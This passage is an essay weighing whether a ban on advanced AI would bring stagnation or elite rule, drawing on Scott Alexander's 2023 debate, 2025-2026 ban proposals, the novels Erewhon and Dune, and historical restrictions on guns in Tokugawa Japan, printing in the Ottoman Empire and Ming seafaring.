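# Would a ban on advanced AI lead to stagnation or rule by an elite?

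## The claim and what it would have to show

Advanced AI means general-purpose computer systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The most capable form, superintelligence, would outdo every human at practically all of it. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have wanted governments to halt or forbid the development of such systems, mostly because they fear that people would lose control of them and that humanity might not survive as a result. One objection is that a successful ban would stop humanity from advancing and leave it ruled by the few who enforce the ban or escape it.

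Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, argued that a world without AI would stagnate or worse in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post reviewed a 2023 online debate about whether to pause AI among forecasters, activists and researchers who all thought it dangerous. Alexander wrote that if AI never arrives, he expects the future to be "short and grim". He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that people end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years if they never get AI at over 50%. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger disputed that conclusion, citing the record of technologies restricted since 1945.

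Alexander thinks the most likely outcome is that people kill themselves with engineered organisms. If they avoid that, he expects some mix of economic and technological stagnation, rising totalitarianism, mob politics, collapsing birth rates and genetic decline (a contested idea) to impoverish the world and rot its institutions. He worries little about these troubles because he thinks they would take a few generations to reach a crisis, and he expects some new technology to overturn the situation first. A ban on AI would remove that rescue, but in his account it would not cause the decline, which is already under way.

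Alexander's two percentages measure different things. The 20% covers the destruction of the world, while the 50% includes both extinction and a collapse like Venezuela's, which is terrible but which a country can survive and perhaps reverse. Both are personal judgements rather than results from a model. He also drew a milder conclusion from them than his phrase suggests. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds of AI going well without adding much to the risk of social collapse, but he feared never getting AI at all.

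### What stagnation would require

Stagnation means that growth in technology and in output per person falls to about zero and stays there. If a ban merely halved the rate of growth, the result would be slower growth, which is a real cost but a different one. To get from a ban to stagnation, five things all have to happen:

1. The ban holds nearly everywhere, for generations.
2. It reaches the systems that would have raised growth, as well as the ones that might have been dangerous.
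3. Growth from every other source dies away.
4. No other technology makes up the difference.
5. The people who live with the result do not repeal the ban.

Alexander himself doubted the first link. Training methods improve and chips get cheaper, so at some point anyone can train a powerful system on a laptop, and he thought governments would be unwilling to take the measures needed after that. He tried an online forecasting tool that predicted runaway AI progress for 2040. Even when he severely limited everyone's computing power in the model, the date moved back only to 2070. That is less than fifty years after he wrote, and the slow troubles on his list would take a few generations to develop. By his numbers, the ban would probably fail at about the time the decline became serious. He called this somewhat but not completely reassuring.

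The fourth link is also weaker than it looks. Alexander could name only one other technology that might overturn the situation, human genetic enhancement, and he thought it would be even easier to ban than AI. His grim future therefore requires banning both, so someone who supports a ban on AI but not on genetic enhancement is not committed to that future.

He did describe one way the chain might hold. California has nearly banned new housing without anyone intending to, by making construction a nuisance, and regulators might likewise slow progress on chips and algorithms until civilisation can no longer advance. Based on his own model of the world, he thought this would not happen, but the general record of regulation made him answer "maybe".

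### What elite control would require

Elite control means lasting rule by a small group that the rest of the population cannot remove or compete with. A government with intrusive powers does not meet this definition if voters can still remove it.

A ban could lead to rule by an elite in two ways. The first is through decline, which is the "rising totalitarianism" on Alexander's list. This requires every step in the chain to stagnation, plus a further step from poverty to tyranny. The second is through enforcement, and it does not depend on growth. As training gets cheaper, the authorities must control more and more ordinary hardware to maintain the ban. Alexander imagined them permitting only home computers of 1990, and later only punch cards. Someone would have to carry out inspections across borders. Then either the inspectors would have to use their position for their own ends, or a national-security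 exemption (a clause that lets a state's military or intelligence services continue work forbidden to everyone else) would have to leave one group holding advanced AI while nobody else may build it. Courts, voters and rival states would have to fail to stop them. Finally, the arrangement would have to become nearly impossible to change, which is called lock-in.

Alexander took the first road seriously and called worries about a world dictatorship "silly". He argued that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that the public will drop an AI ban once it interferes with their laptops and gaming machines. Nora Belrose, by contrast, thought that a successful treaty would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that no arms treaty so far had led to tyranny. Matthew Barnett objected to the comparison with housing. He wrote to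 Alexander that a housing ban can work despite exceptions, but an AI ban in the United States achieves little if someone can train the system in Switzerland.

Barnett is right about that difference, and it does make an AI ban more demanding than any zoning law, but it doesn't follow that governments would do what the ban demands. Barnett himself expected that either states would apply ever harsher international pressure to sustain an indefinite pause, or the pause would collapse. If it collapsed, developers would exploit the overhang, the unused computing power and algorithms that pile up during a halt and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. That would be dangerous, but it would not lead to rule by the enforcers.

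Stagnation and elite control should be judged separately, because some arguments for one count against the other. A ban that some developers evade cannot produce a century without AI. A ban that exempts a secret military laboratory might produce an elite, but technology would keep advancing inside the laboratory. The gradual stifling by regulators that Alexander described would bring stagnation without a ruling elite. Only a strictly enforced, long-lasting ban risks both outcomes.

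### How long, and which machines

A pause is a halt to developing advanced AI that is meant to end, either on a set date or when some condition is met. The 2023 debate produced several kinds: a six-month stop, a stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and a stop that lasts until a regulator is ready. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing advanced AI that has no fixed end. It is permanent only if it is meant or expected never to end. The claim about stagnation applies fully to a permanent ban and hardly at all to a six-month pause. Barnett worries that governments may keep renewing a short pause until it works as a ban, which is called indefinite extension.

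The scope of a ban matters as much as its duration. Participants in the 2023 debate over a pause broadly agreed that governments would forbid only "frontier" models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system, and that smaller models would stay legal or come under a licensing agency. Campaigners have kept to that position. When the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, it said that AI tools could still help to solve humanity's most pressing problems. If narrow systems for medicine, engineering or chemistry stay legal, they go on contributing to growth, and anyone who predicts stagnation has to explain why that contribution would not be enough to prevent it.

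### Who asks for what in late 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most sweeping demand. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. On that reading, the ban would not be permanent. It would also leave room for genetic engineering for intelligence, the one alternative technology that Alexander thought could avert decline.

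The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 70,000 people have signed, with scientists, religious leaders, policymakers and artists among the first. This ban could also be lifted, though meeting both conditions would not guarantee it.

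The signers of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they believe the world lacks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They do not ask for a stop or even a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, although people often mention the letter alongside calls for a ban. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers were all employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, soon gave the number of signers as 1,224 and reported endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, state legislators went a step further,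 though still well short of a ban, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that urged the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office. Several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

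How much growth the bill would forgo depends on its definitions. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have put all advanced AI under the permanent ban. According to press accounts, the bill as introduced defines it as a system that surpasses human abilities, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity, which leaves room for licensed systems at about the human level once the pause ends. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the regulator would adjust every year. Since that test measures training computation rather than breadth of skill, a very large specialised model might fall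 under it too.

Under the bill, the new department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them, and some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These are large powers, but the cabinet department holding them would answer to the president and Congress.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, when Democrats won the House and the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day, but it is unclear whether her colleagues agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and a rival bill that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.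 Sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bill when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who has ruled out mandatory licensing for new models, could veto it. No country is currently close to enacting the kind of ban the claim is about.

### Compared with what?

A future under a ban should be compared with a future without one, because the world will not stay as it is in 2026 either way. Bostrom describes the decision as one between "different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and dangerous technologies other than AI keep improving. With it, those losses might shrink, but AI itself might kill everyone. Critics are mistaken if they blame a ban for deaths or tyranny that would have come anyway, as are supporters who treat a ban as a return to safety.

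This point matters most for the claim about elite control. Sanders defends his bill as a way to keep the future out of the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI concentrates power by default, because it gives rulers and corporations subordinates more loyal than human ones. A critic of the ban therefore has to show that it makes rule by an elite more likely than AI development would, where that development includes the company pauses and government access limits of 2026.

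On stagnation, too, the answer depends on what one expects from AI. Holly Elmore, who organises protests in favour of a pause, complained to Alexander that he had treated continued development as the default and left out the possibility that nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe. If she is right to worry, the choice may be between a poor future and no future. Someone who shares Alexander's 20% estimate of doom can reasonably think a permanent ban is worse than the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard doom as almost certain, could accept his whole forecast about a world without AI and still want the treaty.

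Fiction can suggest how a ban might go wrong, but it cannot show that one would. History can show whether past prohibitions held and who profited from them. Growth models can show what follows from stated assumptions about people and ideas, and models that weigh delay against catastrophe can find the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. A study of enforcement can identify who would hold which powers under a ban. The conduct of AI companies and governments up to late 2026 can show how much restraint and concentration of power there is without one.

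## Fiction: societies that forbade thinking machines

Most images of a civilisation that outlaws thinking machines and then stagnates come from two novelists. The English writer Samuel Butler described such a country in *Erewhon* (1872). The American writer Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) and its five sequels more than ten thousand years after a war in which people destroyed their computers. His characters call that war the Butlerian Jihad, and Plough's *Maniacal Visions* interprets the name as a reference to Butler. In Erewhon, invention stops but nobody gains power from the ban, whereas in Herbert's empire several closed elites take power and some inventors keep working.

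### Erewhon: a law against invention

In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that the first part of the book he wrote was *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in June 1863 by The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In it he applies Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argues that machines develop far faster than animals, that people select useful machines much as nature selects the fit, and that people will end up as the machines' domestic animals, well fed and kindly treated. He then demands "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

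The novel is less absolute. Its narrator crosses a mountain range into Erewhon and finds a people about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. A magistrate discovers his watch and looks at him with hatred. The local museum holds smashed steam engines and an old railway carriage. Erewhon had been well ahead of Victorian England until four or five hundred years earlier (the narrator gives both figures), when a professor wrote a book proving that machines would one day supplant humanity.

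This Book of the Machines takes up three chapters, and its argument is better than its reputation as satire suggests. The professor argues that consciousness appeared on an Earth that once had none, so a new kind may yet appear. Machines have little or no consciousness today, but they have changed more in a thousand years than animals have in millions. When others object that machines cannot reproduce, the professor answers that they do so with human help, just as red clover reproduces with the help of the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system.

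He has more trouble with the objection that people will always be the masters. He answers that anyone who refuses the best machines loses to a rival who uses them, so competition leads people to give up control by small steps that each look sensible. The majority will not resist, because every step brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The professor fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine that exists, and wants to stop them while people still can.

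He also concedes that people stripped of all machinery and mechanical knowledge would be extinct in six weeks, so he asks to destroy only what was invented in the last three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred. The Erewhonians bargained the figure down to 271. They spent several years arguing over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, decided it was dangerous, and set the cutoff just early enough to ban it. Butler is joking, but real limits pose the same difficulty. The exact computing threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill can't be justified over other numbers either. One difference is that the Erewhonians never revised their limit.

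The ban caused misery in the country and then a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists". According to Erewhonian tradition, the war halved the population. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry, invented several new weapons during the fighting, and won. They then wrecked the complicated machines, burned the engineering books and workshops, and wiped out all opposition.

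By the time the narrator reaches Erewhon, no one needs to enforce the law against machines. Breaking it is treated like having typhus, a grave crime in a country that punishes illness, but almost nobody breaks it. Scholars collect fragments of old engines and write treatises on what they did, with no more wish to use them than an English antiquary has to use a flint arrowhead. The novel has no machine inspectors and no nobles with private steam engines. The narrator at first guesses, wrongly, that iron ran short and only the highest nobility could use it. Erewhon has stagnated by consent, and the narrator finds its people healthy, courteous and good at farming.

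The technical stagnation in *Erewhon* is weak evidence about a ban on AI, because the Erewhonians forbade all further mechanical improvement, not just thinking machines. Their law required stagnation, so the novel cannot show whether a narrower law would have the same effect.

The decay of learning in Erewhon looks more like an unintended consequence of the ban. At the Colleges of Unreason, students spend years translating good poetry into a dead "hypothetical language", and examiners fail candidates for being right too often. One professor tells the narrator that progress requires self-seeking, "and therefore we object to progress". But Butler was satirizing England, where schoolboys spent their youth on Latin and Greek, and his narrator remarks that English universities foster mediocrity too. England had not banned machines, so if the satire was fair, universities can stagnate without a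 ban.

In the novel, class power comes up in the argument of a writer who wanted to keep the machines. In the only serious reply to the professor's book, this writer argues that machines are extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal". A rich man who can hire a special train is therefore a more highly developed organism than a poor man who cannot, and only millionaires have a full set of limbs.

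### Dune: the schools that replaced computers

The glossary at the back of *Dune* describes the Butlerian Jihad as a 93-year crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. Its commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind," survives in the Orange Catholic Bible, which delegates from many religions compiled after the war.

An empire of many planets still needs people to calculate, navigate and plan. Early in the novel, a member of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive sisterhood, tells the hero Paul Atreides that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and that schools arose to train them. Mentats learn from childhood to do the work of computers. Spacing Guild navigators take a drug, the spice, that lets them foresee a safe course for a starship. The Bene Gesserit train women in observation, bodily control and persuasion,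 and use these women to steer politics and breed the noble families for chosen traits.

These skills become monopolies because a trained mind, unlike a computer, can't be mass-produced and sold to anyone. A navigator takes years to train, and the Guild decides whom it will teach and carry. No army can reach another planet without the Guild's consent, and the empire counts its years from the beginning of the Guild's monopoly. The desert people of Arrakis, the only source of spice, bribe the Guild to keep satellites out of their sky. A computer that could steer a starship would break the monopoly, so the Guild has a commercial reason to keep the old prohibition in force, whatever danger first justified it.

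Mentats fit the pattern less well, because in *Dune* they advise noble houses rather than rule. Their scarcity benefits the nobles who can afford them.

The rule began as the aim of a war and became scripture, which Paul recites as a lesson ten thousand years later. The old woman, Gaius Helen Mohiam, thinks the wording is wrong and would forbid only a machine that tries to "counterfeit" a human mind. Her version could be much narrower, since a machine might imitate one mental skill, such as plotting a course, without counterfeiting a whole mind. But she offers the correction to Paul in private, and the scripture doesn't change. People who obey a sacred text have little occasion to ask whether its wording still fits the danger, and that gives power to whoever interprets it.

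The ban is also not fully enforced. According to the glossary, two planets known for their machines, Ix and Richese, escaped its more severe effects. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the Ixians are developing a machine to replace the Guild's navigators. The emperor, Leto II, could stop them, but he is one of their customers. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), the navigation machines are in use and the Guild has lost its monopoly. So people with the power to enforce the ban protect those who break it, and the violations eventually weaken one of the elites that the ban created.

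It is hard to say whether Herbert's empire stagnates in the strict sense. Its feudal order lasts ten millennia, but he never indicates output per person, and in the later novels inventors grow new bodies from the cells of the dead and build ships that no seer can detect. The most complete standstill in the series is caused by the emperor Leto II rather than the ban on computers. During his 3,500-year reign, he deliberately confines humanity because he foresees its extinction and wants his subjects to hate confinement so much that they scatter beyond any single ruler's reach.

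### Who ruled before the revolt

Mohiam also tells Paul that the revolt happened because people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, which "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". By her account, an elite who owned the machines was already in control before the revolt. Readers who take *Dune* as a warning against a ban have to weigh the elites that followed the war against the one that preceded it, but the novels give them no way to do so because Herbert never shows the age of machines directly.

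McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, relies on this line to argue that the Jihad was a war on technocracy and never targeted the tools. That goes too far, because the glossary names the machines themselves as targets, and Leto II says in *God Emperor of Dune* that the rebels fought a machine attitude as much as the machines. McBryde is more convincing when he notes that Mohiam is an interested witness, because her order sits near the top of the hierarchy that replaced the old one. He also quotes Herbert's last novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), in which the leader of the Bene Gesserit concludes that "mob motivation" drove the Jihad. Herbert let his characters disagree about the war and did not settle the matter.

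After Frank Herbert's death, his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson explained the war in a series of prequels. *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) and its sequels put a computer mind called Omnius in charge of enslaved human worlds. A small group of people, the Titans, had earlier used machines to conquer the old human empire, but Omnius took power from them. The revolt becomes a war of survival against the machines, and the ban looks like self-defence. A reader who knows the war only from these books will miss Mohiam's point about human masters. The prequels also depict the early decades of the ban, which Frank Herbert left vague. In *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), set eighty years after the defeat of the machines, mobs hunt down forbidden technology while the young sisterhood secretly keeps computers for its breeding records.

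### The same troubles without a ban

Stories in which no government has banned thinking machines describe similar societies. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies them with food, air, music and conversation. They seldom touch one another or go to the surface. Lecturers distrust first-hand observation and praise ideas that have passed through many earlier lecturers. People kiss the Machine's instruction manual as a holy book, and the authorities eventually restore religion in the form of Machine worship.

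Dependence causes this decay. Each technician understands a small part of the Machine, and no one understands the whole. When the repair system begins to fail, people get used to bad air and spoiled music. Then the Machine stops and they die, leaving only some exiles who have survived on the surface. Forster's Central Committee issues decrees, but its members cannot mend the Machine either, so the story ends in ritual and collapse with no elite in real control.

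In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), a scientific elite rules its neighbours by giving them machines while withholding the knowledge of how they work. A colony of scientists on the planet Terminus preserves the technical knowledge of a decaying galactic empire. The colony supplies nuclear power to four neighbouring kingdoms, but only through priests it trains to run the equipment by rote and to believe that the equipment is holy. When the regent of one kingdom sends a fleet against Terminus, the priests shut off the kingdom's power and the flagship's crew mutinies.

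Asimov's planet Askone also bans nuclear devices, on religious grounds, but a trader from the Foundation gets around the ban by tempting an ambitious member of the ruling council with a machine that turns iron into gold. The Foundation's own priesthood doesn't keep its power either, because other rulers see the danger and refuse to admit missionaries. Within a few generations, the Foundation has to rely on trade.

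In *Dune*, "The Machine Stops" and *Foundation*, a population depends on something that few people or none can make or repair. The cause is a ban on computers in *Dune*, reliance on machines in Forster's story and deliberate rationing in Asimov's. If the danger is this dependence, it could also arise in a world that runs on advanced AI that only a few companies, or no one, can understand.

### How much a novel can prove

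A novel can show that a series of events could plausibly follow from one another, but not how often such a series occurs, because the author decides what happens. Alexander doubted that a ban on AI would last, whereas Herbert's fictional ban lasted ten thousand years because he chose that number. People also tend to rate a rich, specific story as more likely than a bare one, although each extra condition can only make it less likely. Novelists would also find very little to write about in a ban that worked quietly or that voters repealed after thirty years.

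Herbert may well have started with the society he wanted in *Dune*, one of dukes, vassals, poisoners and knife duels, and banned computers because they would have spoiled much of it. He dealt with guns in the same way, giving his characters force fields that stop a bullet but let a slow blade through, so they fight with swords. Readers don't take the force fields as a prediction about real warfare, and the ban on computers plays a similar role in the plot. Even without the ban, the setting would favour a small ruling class, because interstellar travel depends on a spice found on only one planet and the emperor commands the most feared soldiers in the galaxy.

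The scope of the ban matters here, as it does in *Erewhon*. Mentats are valuable because Herbert's empire has no computers, not even simple ones. The proposals of 2026 would leave ordinary computers legal, and most would also allow narrow AI programs. The human substitutes for the forbidden systems would be today's scientists, engineers, doctors and programmers. There are many millions of them, trained at thousands of competing institutions, so no guild could easily control the supply. The mechanism would apply better to a licensing scheme that let only two or three firms run the permitted systems, since those firms would have a position like the Guild's and the same motive to defend the rule.

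### From Hoel's essay to the papal encyclical

In June 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" in his newsletter. He proposed banning AI research as the making of abominations, which is how societies treat research on human-animal hybrids. A company would have to show that its system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests and was not conscious as people are. His proposal is far milder than Herbert's commandment, because it might allow a program that only drives cars or reads X-rays.

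The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries doubted that anyone could draw such a line. In *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* he argued that the forbidden abilities might be inseparable from the useful ones, and that a company could find out whether its system had them only by building and testing it. He concluded that only a ban on all AI research would be certain to work, but that it would sacrifice benefits such as self-driving cars, which would save 135,000 lives a year if they prevented just a tenth of the world's road deaths. He also expected North Korea and other hostile states to stay outside any treaty and build strong AI first, the same problem that Ix poses in fiction. He objected to a ban because of the lost benefits and the cheating, and did not predict that the countries that obeyed it would stagnate or that its enforcers would come to rule them.

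Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, went further than Hoel. In a comment on the essay in Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he suggested a pause "not forever, just for a few centuries", since whatever good AI can do will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years. This holds only if civilisation stays rich and stable enough to resume the work, which Alexander doubts. People alive now would get none of the benefit, as Miller more or less grants when he says AI could start by helping our great-great-great-grandchildren.

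Hoel came to stress the danger to the whole species and the fact that only profit-seeking companies controlled the systems, according to the summary of EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*. Writers on the American right have since argued over his slogan. Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.* starts from the premise that markets and technology have gone too far, and that constant innovation has worn out the social fabric and must be balanced against security and stability. For someone who believes that, slower growth is part of a ban's appeal, so a critic would have to predict something much worse than slow growth. Some readers of James Poulos's book *Human Forever* had assumed that he wanted a real jihad, but he rejected the idea in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* and warned that Herbert's war tempts people to repeat its "unholy mistakes".

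In 2026 the phrase spread beyond essays. That April, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to force his way into the company's headquarters. McBryde, citing the Guardian, reports that the man's username on the chat platform Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". He had taken part in online forums linked to the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups distanced themselves from the attack and said that they advocate non-violence. His parents described a mental health crisis. His username is little evidence of how a ban would work, but it links the campaign for a legal prohibition with the mass killing in Herbert's story. Benjamín Labatut opens *The Gods of Logic* (Harper's, 2024) with that killing, wondering whether the Jihad's victims numbered in the millions, billions or trillions before reminding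 the reader that it never happened.

A month after the attack, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) of some 42,300 words about AI. Within days, McBryde writes, users of X and Instagram were announcing that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. One sentence, in which Leo asked everyone "to abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel", lends itself to that reading (quoted in Shapshak, 2026, *AI needs regulation so 'humanity will never lose its beauty'*).

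The rest of the letter is hard to read as a call for a ban. According to Anadolu Agency's *Inside Pope Leo's AI warning and the Vatican's challenge to Big Tech*, Leo accepts technological progress that relieves suffering as long as people do not give up what makes them human, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside him at the launch. The Philippine Star's *Pope Leo XIV talks AI* (2026) presents the encyclical as an argument for regulation. *The Pope's Guide to the AI Revolution* (Brooks, 2026) quotes Matthew Walther, who edits a Catholic literary journal, calling the letter "disappointingly measured and cautious".

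Leo criticizes concentrated power more sharply than he criticizes machines. He writes that when a few people hold control of AI, it tends to become opaque and to escape public oversight, and that making AI more moral "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". The people who hailed him as a Butlerian were thinking of the commandment, but his worry is closer to Mohiam's remark about men with machines.

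## History: rulers who restricted a technology

The best-known cases of a country turning away from a technology are guns in Japan, printing in the Ottoman Empire and ocean-going fleets in China. Each country later had to make concessions to states that had kept developing the technology it had neglected, so critics of a ban on AI can cite all three as warnings. Historians have since substantially revised each story.

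### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese matchlock guns by 1545, and armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. Tokugawa Ieyasu won those wars and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family ruled until 1868. According to Kirkus Reviews, Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 for more than 200 years, until an American fleet arrived.

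Perrin told this as a hopeful story. He thought Japan had proved that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt (1979) quoted that line in a review, *a giant step back*, but could not see how the episode proved it.

Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings. In parts of Kumamoto, a domain governed by a lord under the shogun, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Villagers used them mainly to hunt or scare off animals that damaged crops. A 1588 decree had ordered peasants to hand over all their weapons, but in practice it mostly stopped them from carrying swords, which were a mark of the warrior class.

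Japan's shogunate restricted gunmaking. From 1607 it controlled the workshops at Nagahama, one of the main centres, and it later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that they would not look for other customers. At Sakai, another centre, smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653. By about 1700 they were making around 500 a year by one count and fewer than 50 by another. Gun design also stagnated. Flintlocks, which need no burning cord to fire, were known in Japan from 1643 but were used only as diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

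The shogun and the lords kept their own arsenals, and villagers could have guns under licence. *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's ministry of land and transport (MLIT), says that important officials displayed muskets at home as signs of rank. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, likewise describes guns that were tools for some owners and regalia for others.

A ban on AI with a national-security exemption might create privileged access like the shogunate's, but the shogunate did not use its access to build better guns. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes one explanation, that the government had no need to produce firearms once the lords could not get them. A group that keeps a technology for itself may stop improving it if nobody can threaten the group.

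Japan had more than two centuries of domestic peace, though gun control was only one reason. The shogun also made the lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages and spend heavily on travelling there. Economic historians estimate that output per person rose slowly over the period rather than stagnating, and better muskets would hardly have changed the growth rate. Gun control instead weakened Japan's military. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate could not rearm the country by itself and had to let the lords do so. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, then led the revolt that overthrew the shogunate.

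### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Nobody has produced either decree. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that a Turkish writer pointed out as early as 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted and twentieth-century historians treated as fact.

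Coşgel and colleagues still think the sultans restricted printing in some way. The 1726 decree that allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Ottoman Turkish compared printing to a bride who would be unveiled and not hidden again, which suggests that the sultan was lifting a real prohibition. But any prohibition covered only the Arabic script, in which Ottomans wrote Turkish. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s. From 1588, two Italian merchants were allowed to import books. If the restriction began in 1485, it lasted about 240 years.

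Coşgel and colleagues argue that Ottoman sultans restricted printing to protect their tax revenue. Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made people more willing to pay taxes. The scholars' authority came from teaching texts in person, so cheap books would have weakened that authority and reduced the sultan's revenue.

In their model, θ measures how productively a society uses a new technology. θ equals 1 if nobody uses the technology and θ* if people put it to its best use. Output is proportional to θ, and the ruler's share of that output is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology undermines his support. His revenue is therefore proportional to θe^(γθ), which rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive.

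Suppose a printing press used freely would double output, so θ* = 2. If γ is above −0.5, the ruler gains from allowing every use. If γ is between −0.5 and −1, he does best by allowing use only up to θ = −1/γ. If γ is below −1, any use of the press costs him money, so he forbids it, even though the country would produce twice as much with it.

The same model explains why the Ottomans adopted guns within a few decades of first encountering them. Guns helped the sultan's soldiers conquer land and collect taxes, so γ was positive. General hostility to new things would not explain why the Ottomans accepted guns but restricted the printing press. By 1450, European rulers depended less on the Church for their authority, and they had more to lose by suppressing the press because a printer could move to a neighbouring state. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press there by only 20 years.

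It is less certain that the religious scholars wanted to stop the press. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that they helped to run it. The legal opinion that approved Müteferrika's press excluded books on Islamic law and theology, but it also appointed scholars to check the texts, and senior judges revived the press after his death. Coşgel and colleagues can answer that by then the scholars had lost much of their influence and local notables had become more important to the sultan. Still, if scholars worked with the press in the eighteenth century, one can't assume from their interests alone that they opposed it in the fifteenth.

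Even after printing was permitted, Ottoman Turkish presses published only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes the environment as not ready for Müteferrika's press. The rules remained strict, and the ban on religious subjects excluded many books that people probably wanted. But in the decade after 1831, when religious books were legal, they made up only 60 of the 278 titles from six new presses. The ban on religious subjects therefore doesn't fully explain the earlier shortage, and low demand probably mattered as much as the law.

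The link between restricted printing and economic decline is weaker still. Wages in Istanbul were already well below those in north-western Europe at the start of the sixteenth century, before printing could have made much difference. Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), says that many scholars who have begun to doubt that the ban existed still ask why Ottomans did not print, and so still assume that print would have revolutionised their society.

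### The Ming fleets and the ban on sea trade

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven huge fleets across the Indian Ocean under Zheng He, a court eunuch. The first carried about 27,000 men, and later ones reached East Africa. Then the voyages stopped, and in time Chinese shipbuilders lost the ability to build ships as large as Zheng He's.

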